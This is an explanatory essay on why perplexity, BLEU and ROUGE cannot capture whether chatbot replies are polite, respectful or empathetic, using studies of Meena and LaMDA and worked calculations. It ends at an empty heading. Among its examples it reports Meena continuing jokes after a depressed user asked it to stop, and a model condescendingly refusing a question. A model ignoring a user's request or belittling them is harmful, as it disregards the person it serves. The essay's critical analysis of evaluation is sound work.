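# Why perplexity, BLEU and ROUGE cannot show whether a dialogue response is socially appropriate

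## Where the scores came from and what "socially appropriate" means

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. It takes the conversation so far (the context) and generates the next turn (the response). Researchers have long scored these responses automatically, and three scores became standard. Perplexity measures how well the system's underlying model predicts text that people wrote. BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a response shares with a reference, which is a reply that a person wrote to the same context. None of the three formulas contains a term for whether a response is kind, respectful or fitting between the two speakers. The scores can reflect these qualities only indirectly, through the human text used as the standard of comparison.

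Developers wanted such scores because chat is hard to evaluate. The developers of a flight-booking system can count how often it books the right flight, but conversation for its own sake has no comparable measure of success. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) traces the difficulty to this lack. It describes the alternative, having people talk with the systems and rate them, as subjective, slow and expensive. An automatic score takes seconds to compute, and developers can use it to tune a system as well as to compare finished ones.

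### Three borrowed scores

BLEU appeared in 2002 as a score for machine translation. A translation has to carry the meaning of its source sentence, so two competent translators tend to use many of the same words, and counting shared words is a reasonable shortcut for judging quality. Researchers on automatic summarisation soon copied the idea. Lin and Hovy's *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* found that human judges of summaries agreed poorly with one another, but that BLEU-style counts still had encouraging correlations with their judgements. The ROUGE package followed in 2004. To explain the need for it, Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, would take over 3,000 hours of human work.

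Perplexity, the oldest of the three scores, comes from language modelling, the task of assigning probabilities to text. Speech-recognition engineers relied on it for many years because it was simple and quick to compute. By the late 1990s, they knew that some language models had much lower perplexity than others without a matching drop in recognition errors.

The move to chatbots began when Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated replying as a kind of translation. They trained a translation system on about 1.3 million Twitter conversations to turn a post into a reply. They also tested whether BLEU, a score used for translation, agreed with human judgement. For each pair of systems, they picked 200 posts and had three workers per post choose the better of the two systems' replies. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace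 for small paid tasks. BLEU was higher for the system the workers preferred in four of the five comparisons that included a BLEU score. In the fifth, the workers preferred the translation system for 59% of the posts, but a rival that retrieved existing tweets had nearly double its BLEU score (1.53 against 0.84, both extremely low). Ritter and colleagues concluded that BLEU had some agreement with people, though perhaps not enough to be useful yet.

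They paid one cent per judgement, so a comparison of two systems cost six dollars before fees. Delay was probably a bigger obstacle to this kind of human evaluation than money, since a developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a system in a day.

Others adopted the overlap scores anyway. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) cite six dialogue papers from 2011 to 2016 that borrowed scores from translation or summarisation. They point out that these scores had a record of correlating with human judgement in those fields, but that nobody had tested this thoroughly for dialogue. Although they are severe critics of BLEU, they misreport a result behind the early warning. They describe the Twitter translation system as beating the retrieval systems in both BLEU and human ratings, but it beat only one of the two on BLEU.

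Perplexity came into use for dialogue with neural networks that generate a reply word by word. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, trained such networks on about 196,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts and compared them by perplexity. They argued that perplexity suited the task because a context allows many good replies, and perplexity always measures the probability a model assigns to the exact reply in the script, even when the model would have generated a different one. But they wanted dialogues that were coherent in grammar and meaning, and they conceded that it was unclear how well perplexity tracked this. They used it anyway because it had worked well in translation, speech recognition and image captioning.

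The only stated goal was coherence. Serban and colleagues also wrote that their model was meant to emulate the dialogues in its training corpus, and film characters often lie to, threaten and insult one another.

### Two meanings of "appropriate"

The word "appropriate" appears throughout this literature. Ritter and colleagues told their workers that an appropriate response should be on the same topic as the post and should "make sense" as a reply to it. Liu and colleagues had volunteers rate responses from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "not appropriate or sensible given the context" and 5 meant very reasonable. In instructions like these, "appropriate" means *sensible*, in that the response is on topic and follows from what came before. *Socially appropriate* has a different meaning, which is that the response fits the norms of conduct between these speakers in this situation.

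A response can have either of the two properties without the other. Suppose a user writes, "I burned the dinner again." The response "Of course you did, you're hopeless in a kitchen" is on topic and makes sense, but it is rude. The response "Thank you for telling me, and I hope you have a wonderful time in Spain" is polite but has nothing to do with dinner. A rater who strictly followed the Twitter instructions would have to choose the rude response.

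Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, offer a vocabulary for the difference. They divide appropriateness into three forms:

- **Technical-discursive** appropriateness is keeping to the rules without which a conversation breaks down, such as not contradicting oneself, giving reasons for claims and flagging uncertainty. Sensibleness, as dialogue papers measure it, belongs here.
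- **Social** appropriateness is keeping to norms that vary with culture and with the relationship between the speakers. Politeness is the main example. In the United States "how are you?" is part of the greeting, while in Germany the question usually brings a sincere answer.
- **Moral** appropriateness is what any speaker owes any other. It rules out demeaning or deceiving people, and it includes positive duties. If a user mentions grieving for a grandmother who has just died, a chatbot that ends the conversation to stay out of trouble has failed the user. So has a chatbot that lets a racist remark pass without objection.

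For judging the three scores, "socially appropriate" covers both social and moral appropriateness. The line between them is not sharp. Kempt and colleagues class slurs as a moral matter, yet they note that members of some subcultures greet each other with slurs that would shock an outsider. They first describe moral norms as independent of context, but later acknowledge that the setting affects them too, since a villain in a novel may say things that a chatbot speaking for itself may not.

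The invented exchanges below give one case for each part of social appropriateness. Every response in the last column is sensible.

| Part | Context | A response that fits | A sensible response that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Could you tell me when the library closes?" | "At eight, so you still have a couple of hours." | "Eight. It's written on the door, if you can read." |
| Respect | "I left school at fifteen. What does inflation mean?" | "It means that prices in general are going up, so the same money buys less." | "Prices going up. The rest would be over your head." |
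| Empathy | "My grandmother died on Sunday and I can't concentrate." | "I'm so sorry. Would you like to talk about her?" | "Poor concentration is common after a death. It usually passes." |
| Reaction to harmful remarks | "Foreigners moved in next door, so I'm locking up my tools." | "Being foreign doesn't make anyone a thief. Have you met them?" | "Good idea. A decent padlock costs about twenty dollars." |
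| Fit to relationship and culture | "Good morning, this is Professor Tanaka. Did my report reach you?" | "Good morning, Professor. Yes, it came yesterday, thank you." | "Yep, got it, mate!" |

The responses in the last column go wrong in different ways. The library answer adds an insult to correct information. The answer about grief contains nothing offensive but leaves something out. The padlock answer is helpful and even friendly, but it goes along with a prejudice. No list of forbidden words would catch any of the five. Kempt and colleagues make a similar point against developers who treat safety as the only standard of conduct. They argue that two responses can both be safe and still differ in social and moral quality, and that a test that only sorts safe from unsafe cannot rank them.

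They also consider human ratings. Google had people rate its chatbot LaMDA for whether responses were sensible, specific and interesting, among other things, and rated safety separately. One can imagine, they write, a chatbot that is specific, sensible and even helpful while using mean-spirited language and slurs. This thought experiment shows only that the two kinds of quality can be separated in principle. Finding out how often they separate in real systems would require measurement.

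### How to read the correlations

To test a score, researchers collect human ratings of the same responses and calculate how closely the scores and ratings are correlated. *Pearson correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. *Spearman correlation* compares rank orders, so it reaches 1 whenever a higher score always goes with a higher rating, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. With one score and one rating, *R-squared* is the square of the Pearson correlation and gives the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight line through the scores accounts for. A Pearson correlation of 0.4 therefore leaves 84% of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

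Human ratings are noisy too, and two statistics describe how noisy. *Kappa* corrects the raters' agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters most when one label is common. If two raters each call 90% of responses acceptable, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. The Twitter study used a close relative of kappa that sets chance at 50% for a choice between two replies. Its values were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, which means two workers picked the same reply 60 to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues reported a median kappa of about 0.55 and excluded 2 of their 25 volunteers for agreeing too little with the rest. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle many raters and missing ratings, and on a five-point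 scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For both kappa and alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

High agreement among raters does not show that they judged social appropriateness. Raters who all follow an instruction to look only at the topic will agree closely on their scores for a set of replies, even if the replies are rude.

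The meaning of a correlation also depends heavily on what each point stands for. In a *response-level* correlation, each point is one response, with its score and rating. In a *system-level* correlation, each point is a whole system, with its average score and average rating. Suppose three systems have average scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and average ratings of 2, 3 and 4. The system-level correlation is a perfect 1, but within each system the scores may be unrelated to which responses people liked. Lin tested ROUGE at the system level. For single-document summaries from 2001, there were 12 systems with 149 judged summaries each, so those correlations rest on 12 points. Researchers usually report perplexity as one figure for a whole test set, which is partly why Liu and colleagues left it out of their response-level study.

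For social conduct, individual responses often matter more than a system's average. A system that treats 999 users kindly would still have an excellent average if it told the thousandth that nobody would miss them.

Whether a score can stand in for social appropriateness therefore depends on whether it tracks general quality, meaning how good or sensible people say a response is when asked, and whether general quality tracks social quality. Most of the published evidence on BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity in dialogue concerns the first relationship, and good results there don't show that a score also tracks social quality. If a score correlates at 0.6 with general quality, and general quality correlates at 0.6 with social quality, the correlation between the score and social quality can still lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Narrowing that range requires comparing the score directly with ratings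 of social quality.

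## Perplexity: how well a model predicts human replies

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Perplexity is a single number that summarizes how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. To evaluate a dialogue system, researchers usually calculate perplexity on a set of human replies, giving the model the context of each one.

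### The formula

Take a human reply y of T tokens, written in answer to a context c. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, set out the standard calculation in two steps. The first is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | c) + log p(y₂ | c, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | c, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

Each p is the probability that the model gave to a token, given the context and the earlier tokens of the reply. The logarithms are natural ones. The second step turns the average back into an ordinary number:

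perplexity = exp(NLL)

Suppose a reply has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or 2.83. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for an even choice among 2.83 tokens. For a whole test set, researchers average the negative logarithms over all the tokens in all the replies, so a long reply counts for more than a short one.

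Lower perplexity is better. The minimum is 1, which a model reaches only if it gives a probability of 1 to every token the person wrote. There is no maximum, and perplexity is infinite if the model gives even one of those tokens a probability of zero.

An insult and a compliment whose tokens have the same probabilities contribute exactly the same amount to the score.

### Human replies and generated replies

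Researchers apply the formula in two ways, and the results go by the same name although they measure different things.

More commonly, researchers score human replies under the system's own model, as Serban and colleagues did with film dialogue. The system generates no replies in this test, so perplexity measures only the model that supplies the probabilities, not the *decoding* procedure that uses them to pick a reply's tokens.

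A model's replies can vary greatly with the decoding procedure, even though its perplexity stays the same. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked Meena, a chatbot they built at Google, why it liked the ocean. They used two decoding procedures on one model with a perplexity of 10.2. Beam search, which looks for the most likely reply as a whole, returned ten variations on two sentences, including "I don't like the ocean, I love the ocean." Random sampling from the model's probabilities produced replies about snorkelling, studying marine biology in Hawaii and growing up in the desert.

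The other way to use perplexity is to score generated replies under a language model, either the system's own or a separate one. This score depends on what the system generates, but a low perplexity means only that the reply is predictable. In the Meena paper, all ten repetitive beam-search replies had higher likelihood scores than all ten sampled replies.

Predictability still helps somewhat in avoiding nonsense. Meena samples several candidate replies and keeps the most probable. With 20 candidates, its combined rating for sense and specificity was about ten percentage points higher than with one. With 400, its replies made less sense than with 20. Predictability seems unlikely to help even that much with social conduct, because a rude reply such as "shut up" can be predictable in a quarrel, just as "I'm sorry for your loss" is predictable after news of a death.

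### Comparing one system with another

Perplexity is still used to measure progress. In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared yardstick for AI developers and gave figures for OpenAI's models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe those figures as measured on held-out data from OpenAI's own codebase. Kaplan (2026) responded in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's figures and a list of drawbacks. The exchange concerns models' capabilities and does not address how they treat people.

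Even as a measure of ability, perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty in the post, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. It arises partly because developers split text into tokens differently. In the four-token example, the probability of the whole reply was 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/64. Another model that gave the same reply the same probability would predict it equally well, but its perplexity would be 8 if it split the reply into two tokens and 2 if it split it into six.

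Meena's perplexity of 10.2 is per token, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 word pieces. Its training text contained 61 billion tokens and 40 billion words, or about 1.5 tokens per word, so the same performance would be a perplexity of roughly 35 per word. Researchers can make models comparable by dividing the total log-probability by the number of words or characters instead of tokens, but only if they have the probabilities each model assigned to the text.

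Researchers often can't get the token probabilities they need to calculate perplexity. Chatbots that run on handwritten rules may not have any, and companies can keep those of a commercial model private. When Adiwardana and colleagues compared Meena with two established chatbots, XiaoIce and Mitsuku, they had volunteers chat with both through their public apps. Such apps return replies without probabilities, so human ratings were the only common measure.

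Developers now build assistants by first training a model to predict a huge corpus (*pretraining*) and then training it further to behave as an assistant (*post-training*). Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text, does not depend on post-training, where models learn, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of the training meant to improve conduct therefore happens after this loss is measured.

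Measuring perplexity again after post-training doesn't solve this. In a study of how well language models can imitate human users, Kang and colleagues measured the perplexity of openly available models before and after post-training. The figures below, for 1,024 Reddit conversations, show how well each model predicted the comment a person wrote and how well it predicted one it generated itself.

| Model | Human comments, before | Human comments, after | Own comments, before | Own comments, after |
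|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

All of the post-trained models predicted human replies less well than their pretrained versions did, but predicted their own replies better. The size of the change varied widely, and part of it may come from the prompts, because the pretrained models received only the conversation, while the post-trained ones were also told to play a Reddit user. On messages that people had sent to AI assistants, Qwen3-14B's perplexity rose much less, from 3.8 to 6.4.

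Nobody in this study rated the models' conduct, so it can't show that the post-trained models were more polite or kinder. Qwen3-14B's perplexity rose from 13.3 to 86.0 because the model had moved away from the way people write on Reddit. That could be an improvement or a loss, so the rise doesn't show that the model had become ruder.

### Why a kinder model can score worse

Simple arithmetic shows how improving a model can raise its perplexity. Suppose a corpus contains many replies to "I burned the dinner again." Of these, 70% are a kind reply, "Bad luck, shall we order something?", and 30% are a cruel one, "Of course you did, you're hopeless in a kitchen." For simplicity, each reply counts as a single token, and the system samples replies according to the model's probabilities.

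A model that matches the corpus gives the kind reply a probability of 0.7 and the cruel one 0.3. Its average negative log-likelihood on the corpus is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, and its perplexity is exp(0.611) = 1.84.

A model that gives the kind reply a probability of 0.99 does slightly better on the 70% of cases where people were kind, but it assigns a probability of only 0.01 to what people wrote in the other 30%. Its average is 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605 = 1.389, and its perplexity is 4.01. This model would insult one user in a hundred instead of three in ten, but its score is more than twice as bad.

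| How often the model gives the kind reply | Perplexity on the corpus |
|---|---|
| 15% | 3.96 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.84 |
| 90% | 2.15 |
| 99% | 4.01 |
| 99.9% | 7.95 |
| 100% | infinite |

Measured by perplexity, a model that insults 85% of users scores slightly better than one that is kind to 99% of them, and a model that never insults anyone gets the worst possible score.

The logarithm of any model's perplexity is the sum of the corpus's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how varied human replies are and is the same for every model. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the corpus. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and the divergence is 0 for the matching model and 0.778 for the kinder one. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the corpus shares exactly, so any departure from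 the corpus raises perplexity, whether it makes the replies kinder or crueller.

Kang and colleagues describe pretrained models as mixtures of many possible speakers, each with their own emotions, beliefs and goals. This is useful in a model meant to imitate the public. The people who replied to news of a burned dinner presumably included both patient partners and bullies, and a model reaches the lowest perplexity by matching the probability of each kind of reply to how often people wrote it. But developers normally want a chatbot to reply only as the patient partner would.

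The example is artificial because real replies have many tokens, most of which have little to do with manners. If each reply in the example had 20 tokens and the two models predicted everything else equally well, the gap of 0.778 would shrink to 0.039 per token. The matching model might then have a perplexity of 10.0 and the kinder one 10.4. The penalty for kindness would be small, but a thirtyfold drop in insults would also barely change perplexity. When Adiwardana and colleagues replaced a standard network design with a newer one, perplexity fell from 10.7 to 10.2, a larger change. A developer who saw only the two perplexities could not tell whether the network had improved or the model's manners had changed.

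One could also test the models on a better corpus. If 99% of the replies in the test set were kind, the kinder model would have a perplexity of 1.06 and the other 1.44, so the ranking would reverse. Researchers have measured perplexity on collections of empathetic and prosocial replies. This is a sensible use of the score, but the people who chose or wrote the replies have made the judgement about conduct. Perplexity measures how closely a model fits their choices, and only in contexts like those in the collection.

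To reach low perplexity, a model plausibly has to capture some facts about social life, such as who is speaking to whom and in what mood, but this doesn't necessarily make its own replies more polite. Suppose that half of the burned-dinner conversations are between people on good terms, who give the kind reply 95% of the time, and half are between people who are already fighting, who give it 45% of the time. The overall share of kind replies is still 70%. A model that can't tell the two situations apart has a perplexity of 1.84, and one that can has a perplexity of 1.56. The second model's replies would fit their contexts better, but both models would insult 30% of users.

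Lower perplexity can therefore go with more sensible replies and unchanged conduct. Google's work on two chatbots provides evidence on both points.

### Meena: perplexity and sensible replies

The strongest result in favour of perplexity comes from Adiwardana and colleagues. They trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, solely to lower perplexity. They also trained other versions with different numbers of layers, training lengths and network designs, then checked whether the versions with lower perplexity gave better replies.

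Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it would suit dozens of other remarks, so it isn't specific. The *sensibleness and specificity average*, or SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. The specificity question was meant to catch empty replies. The team built a dummy chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific.

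The team had each version reply to the same 1,477 short contexts. Workers also chatted with each version about anything they liked, in 100 conversations of at least 14 turns each. R-squared between perplexity and SSA was 0.94 with the fixed contexts and 0.93 in the free conversations. The 0.93 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.96, which is negative because SSA rose as perplexity fell. The best version reached an SSA of 72%, against 86% for people.

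The result surprised the team, since earlier work had found that automatic scores such as BLEU correlated poorly with human judgement. It is good evidence that perplexity can replace expensive human ratings of sense and specificity while a team is improving one model. The two forms of the test also agreed, so the result is unlikely to have depended on a lucky choice of contexts.

But this is a system-level correlation across only versions of one chatbot. All the versions used the same decoding procedure and learned from the same conversations, with the same mix of kind and unkind replies, so the experiment could not show how perplexity changes when a chatbot's conduct changes. Adiwardana and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the trend continues at lower perplexities.

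Perplexity did not fully measure even general quality. The team later raised Meena's SSA from 72% to 79% by adjusting the decoding and adding a rule that removed replies with long repeated passages. Neither change altered the underlying model, so its perplexity stayed the same.

The workers were not asked whether replies were socially appropriate. In one of the paper's labelled samples, Meena responded to "You must have read a lot of books" with "Reading's for nerds", and the reply got full marks for being sensible and specific. A friend might take this as a joke, but a stranger who meant the remark as a compliment would be rebuffed. In another sample, the other speaker asked whether they looked nerdy, and DialoGPT, a rival chatbot, replied, "I know because you look like your mom", which also got full marks. Both labels are correct under the workers' instructions, because both replies make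 sense and neither would suit many other contexts.

A worse case appears among the paper's examples of repetition. A user told Meena that they were quite depressed and asked for a lame joke. After several jokes, the user said they didn't want any more, but Meena kept producing variations of the same punchline. The team chose this conversation as an especially bad example of repeated wording, and their rule against repetition was meant to fix the wording. Many readers would be more troubled that the chatbot ignored a depressed person's request to stop.

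Adiwardana and colleagues list empathy among the things their work does not cover, and they suggest adding it to future ratings. They kept to two simple questions because more subjective ones had produced less agreement among workers in pilot studies. Agreement on the two questions was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity.

The results for XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot whose designers emphasised empathy, hint at how far the two kinds of quality can diverge. The volunteers who chatted with it reported that its replies showed empathy and personality, but its SSA was only 31%, the lowest of the chatbots in the free conversations. The comparison was not quite fair to XiaoIce, because most of the volunteers shared one account, which interferes with the profile that the system builds of its user, and they probably reached a limited version of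 it. The remarks about empathy were also impressions, not ratings. Still, SSA alone would not have shown a developer that people found the chatbot warm.

Low perplexity also did not make Meena safe enough for its developers to rely on the model alone. They had removed messages from the training data that a commercial classifier flagged as potentially unsafe or offensive, but for the full version they still added a separate classifier to screen out potentially sensitive or toxic candidate replies. The 79% score is for the system with this filter.

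### LaMDA: larger models, hardly safer replies

*LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a later family of Google dialogue models with the same name, comes closer to testing conduct. Google trained models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters to predict the next token in public dialogues and other web text.

For the quality ratings, the models replied to Meena's 1,477 contexts. The safety test used 1,458 turns from 1,166 dialogues in which people had tried to provoke bad replies. Three raters checked each reply against a list of rules. A reply counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two raters said the reply did not break it.

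The rules only partly overlap with social appropriateness. They forbid slurs, stereotypes that promote hatred, belittling the victims of a tragedy and a lack of reasonable sensitivity about a death. They also forbid giving investment advice, making medical claims and taking sides in an election, which are things a polite and caring person might well do.

Without further training, quality generally rose with model size, while safety barely did. *LaMDA* gives the same explanation as the arithmetic above. Pretraining optimises only perplexity, on a corpus that contains both safe and unsafe examples, so a larger model learns the distribution of that corpus more accurately, including the unsafe part. The paper also cites an earlier study, with safety guidelines based on human rights principles, that found no effect of scale on toxicity.

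This comparison uses model size as an indirect measure of perplexity, which is reasonable because larger models trained on the same text usually predict it better. A stricter test would plot safety against each model's perplexity, as the Meena team did for sense and specificity, and would include more than three model sizes. The contexts were also deliberately provocative, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, in which safety may have been high at every size.

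The finding bears on both uses of perplexity. The pretrained models generated 16 candidate replies and selected one by its log-likelihood and length, which is close to choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity. This selection did not make up for what the models had learned from the corpus. In one example from the paper, a pretrained model played Mount Everest for educational purposes. When a user asked how tall it was, it refused to answer and added, "You are probably not worthy of such information… yet." The reply is on topic and in character. The paper uses it to illustrate a lack of helpfulness, but it is also condescending.

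A comparatively small amount of human judgement did improve safety. People held about 8,000 conversations with the system, 48,000 turns in all, and raters labelled the replies by the safety rules. The developers then trained the model to predict these labels. Given a context, a reply and the word "unsafe", it learned to predict whether a 1 or a 0 should follow. The developers also used the predictions to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million from the original corpus and trained the model further on them. The finished system generates several candidate replies, discards those whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by predicted quality, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness.

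Safety improved significantly, even though all the labelled data for quality, safety and factual accuracy together amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. The same network generates the replies and judges their safety by predicting a token, so relying on prediction did not prevent the model from judging safety. Pretraining had taught the model which replies people write, but it needed labelled examples to learn which of those replies people consider acceptable. Even then, the largest model's replies scored well below the crowd workers' own on safety.

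The labels also left out much of ordinary good manners. *LaMDA* describes safety and quality as a minimum for an appropriate reply and argues that researchers should measure politeness separately. Replying "Yep, got it, mate!" to Professor Tanaka would break none of the paper's safety rules, but language that is too casual or too formal may make a user uncomfortable even when it harms nobody. This matters much more in some cultures than in others.

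## BLEU and ROUGE: counting words shared with a reference reply

BLEU and ROUGE compare the text of a response with a reference reply. Researchers can therefore apply them to chatbots whose token probabilities they can't get, but they need a reference for every context. Both scores count *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words. "I am so sorry" contains four unigrams (single words), three bigrams ("I am", "am so", "so sorry"), two trigrams and one 4-gram.

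### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues built BLEU in 2002 on precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to exploit, because "so so so so" would score 100% against any reference that contains "so". They therefore *clipped* the count, which means that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Against a reference with one "so", the silly response now gets 1/4. For each length n:

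p_n = clipped matches of length n / number of n-grams of length n in the response

The formula that Liu and colleagues print for n-gram precision divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, which would make it a measure of recall. This is probably a slip.

BLEU-N takes the geometric mean of the precisions up to length N, usually 4, and multiplies it by a *brevity penalty* (BP):

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

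BP = 1 if the response is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / response length)

Without the penalty, very short responses would score too high. The single word "Sorry" has perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains it, but if the reference has nine words, the penalty multiplies the score by exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

A geometric mean is zero whenever one of its parts is zero, so a response that shares no 4-gram with the reference has a BLEU-4 of zero, however many single words match. This matters a great deal when scoring single responses, but little when BLEU is used as Papineni and colleagues intended, adding up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warned that sentence-level BLEU scores can be meaningless for this reason.

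The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which replaces a zero count with a small constant. Even with smoothing, Liu and colleagues found only four examples with a BLEU-4 above one billionth. They concluded that BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 act as noisy, scaled-down versions of BLEU-2, and recommended BLEU-2 to anyone who insists on using BLEU for dialogue.

### ROUGE

ROUGE-N turns the question round and measures how much of the reference the response recovers:

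ROUGE-N = matches of length n / number of n-grams of length n in the reference

This suits summaries, which should cover the main points of a text. ROUGE-L, the version that dialogue researchers use most, replaces n-grams with the *longest common subsequence* (LCS). This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall (R), and dividing by the length of the response gives precision (P). ROUGE-L combines the two:

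ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

This form gives precision and recall equal weight. Lin's original formula also lets the user weight recall more heavily.

### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died this morning," and the reference reply is "I am so sorry that must be very hard". A chatbot responds, "I am so glad that must be very funny". Both replies have nine words, so BLEU's brevity penalty is 1.

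Seven of the response's nine words occur in the reference, all but "glad" and "funny". Five of its eight bigrams match, as do three of its seven trigrams and one of its six 4-grams ("that must be very"). BLEU-2 is the square root of 7/9 × 5/8, or 0.70. BLEU-4 is the fourth root of 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 × 1/6, or 0.43. The longest common subsequence, "I am so that must be very", has seven words, so precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 7/9, or 0.78.

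The table compares this response with two kind ones.

| Response | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am so glad that must be very funny" | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| "I am sorry to hear that" | 0.22 | 0 | 0.53 |
| "Oh no losing a friend hurts want to talk" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores rank the cruel response first and the warmest one last. The cruel response stays far ahead even with smoothing, which replaces zero counts with a small constant that the researcher chooses. With 0.1, "I am sorry to hear that" gets a BLEU-4 of 0.06, and with 0.001 it gets 0.006.

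A competent chatbot is unlikely to produce this insult, and a few such cases would barely change an average over thousands of responses. The example is still useful for distinguishing several faults that need different fixes.

### What the counts miss

The warm response scores zero because people can answer a message well in many ways that share no words. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines in favour of something active, while the model's response agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's has a BLEU score of 0.

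Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, measured how much good replies to the same conversation differ. They had crowd workers write replies to short conversations, mostly from material for learners of English, and released eight references for each. The average *Jaccard distance* between replies, which is the proportion of the different words in two replies that appear in only one of them, was about 0.9. At that distance, two replies of ten different words each share about two words, which may well be "I" and "the". The task probably exaggerated the variety a little, since each worker had to give at least two replies to a conversation and would tend to avoid repeating themselves.

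The cruel response scores well because changing one or two words can reverse the social meaning of a sentence. Changing "so" to "not" in the reference gives "I am not sorry that must be very hard". Changing "very" to "really" instead gives a sentence as kind as the original. Both versions have a BLEU-2 of 0.82 and a ROUGE-L of 0.89.

Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, criticise both scores as measures of summaries because adding a few negations to a reference creates a text that means the opposite but still scores highly. For each of 300 sentences, they also tested whether the scores could correctly rank other sentences that followed from it, were unrelated to it or contradicted it. The rank correlation with the right order was 0.26 for ROUGE and 0.22 for BLEU, against 0.74 for a neural network trained to judge similarity. (The paper's text and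 table captions disagree about which figures belong to this test, and these follow the captions.) The test used general English sentences, so it shows that the scores handle contradiction poorly but doesn't measure how often this affects chatbots.

BLEU and ROUGE also give every word equal weight. The cruel response gets all its credit from "I", "am", "so", "that", "must", "be" and "very", which would fit congratulations as well as condolences. "Sorry" and "hard" carry most of the sympathy in the reference but are only two of its nine words. Counting only such content words would reduce the insult's score to zero and put "I am sorry to hear that" first. That would help in this example, but "I am not sorry that it is hard" would also score well, because it contains both words.

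The formulas also don't take the context as input. The reference carries some information about it, since its writer had read the conversation, but the formulas don't distinguish harmless differences from the reference from hurtful ones. If the reference is the same, adding "mate" to a reply lowers its score by the same amount whether the reply goes to Professor Tanaka or to an old friend.

The reference may itself be rude. Researchers often take references from social media or film scripts and treat whatever somebody wrote as the correct answer. In the corpus of replies to "I burned the dinner again" from the discussion of perplexity, 70% were kind and 30% cruel. The two replies have no words in common, so each scores 1 against itself and 0 against the other. A system that always gives the kind reply would average 0.70, one that gives each reply as often as it appears in the corpus 0.58,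 and one that always gives the cruel reply 0.30.

The kinder system does better on overlap than on perplexity here, because a system scores highest on overlap by always giving the reply that matches the most references. This helps the kinder system only if most of the references are kind. In a quarrel where 70% of people replied with the insult, a system that always insulted would score highest.

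### Several references

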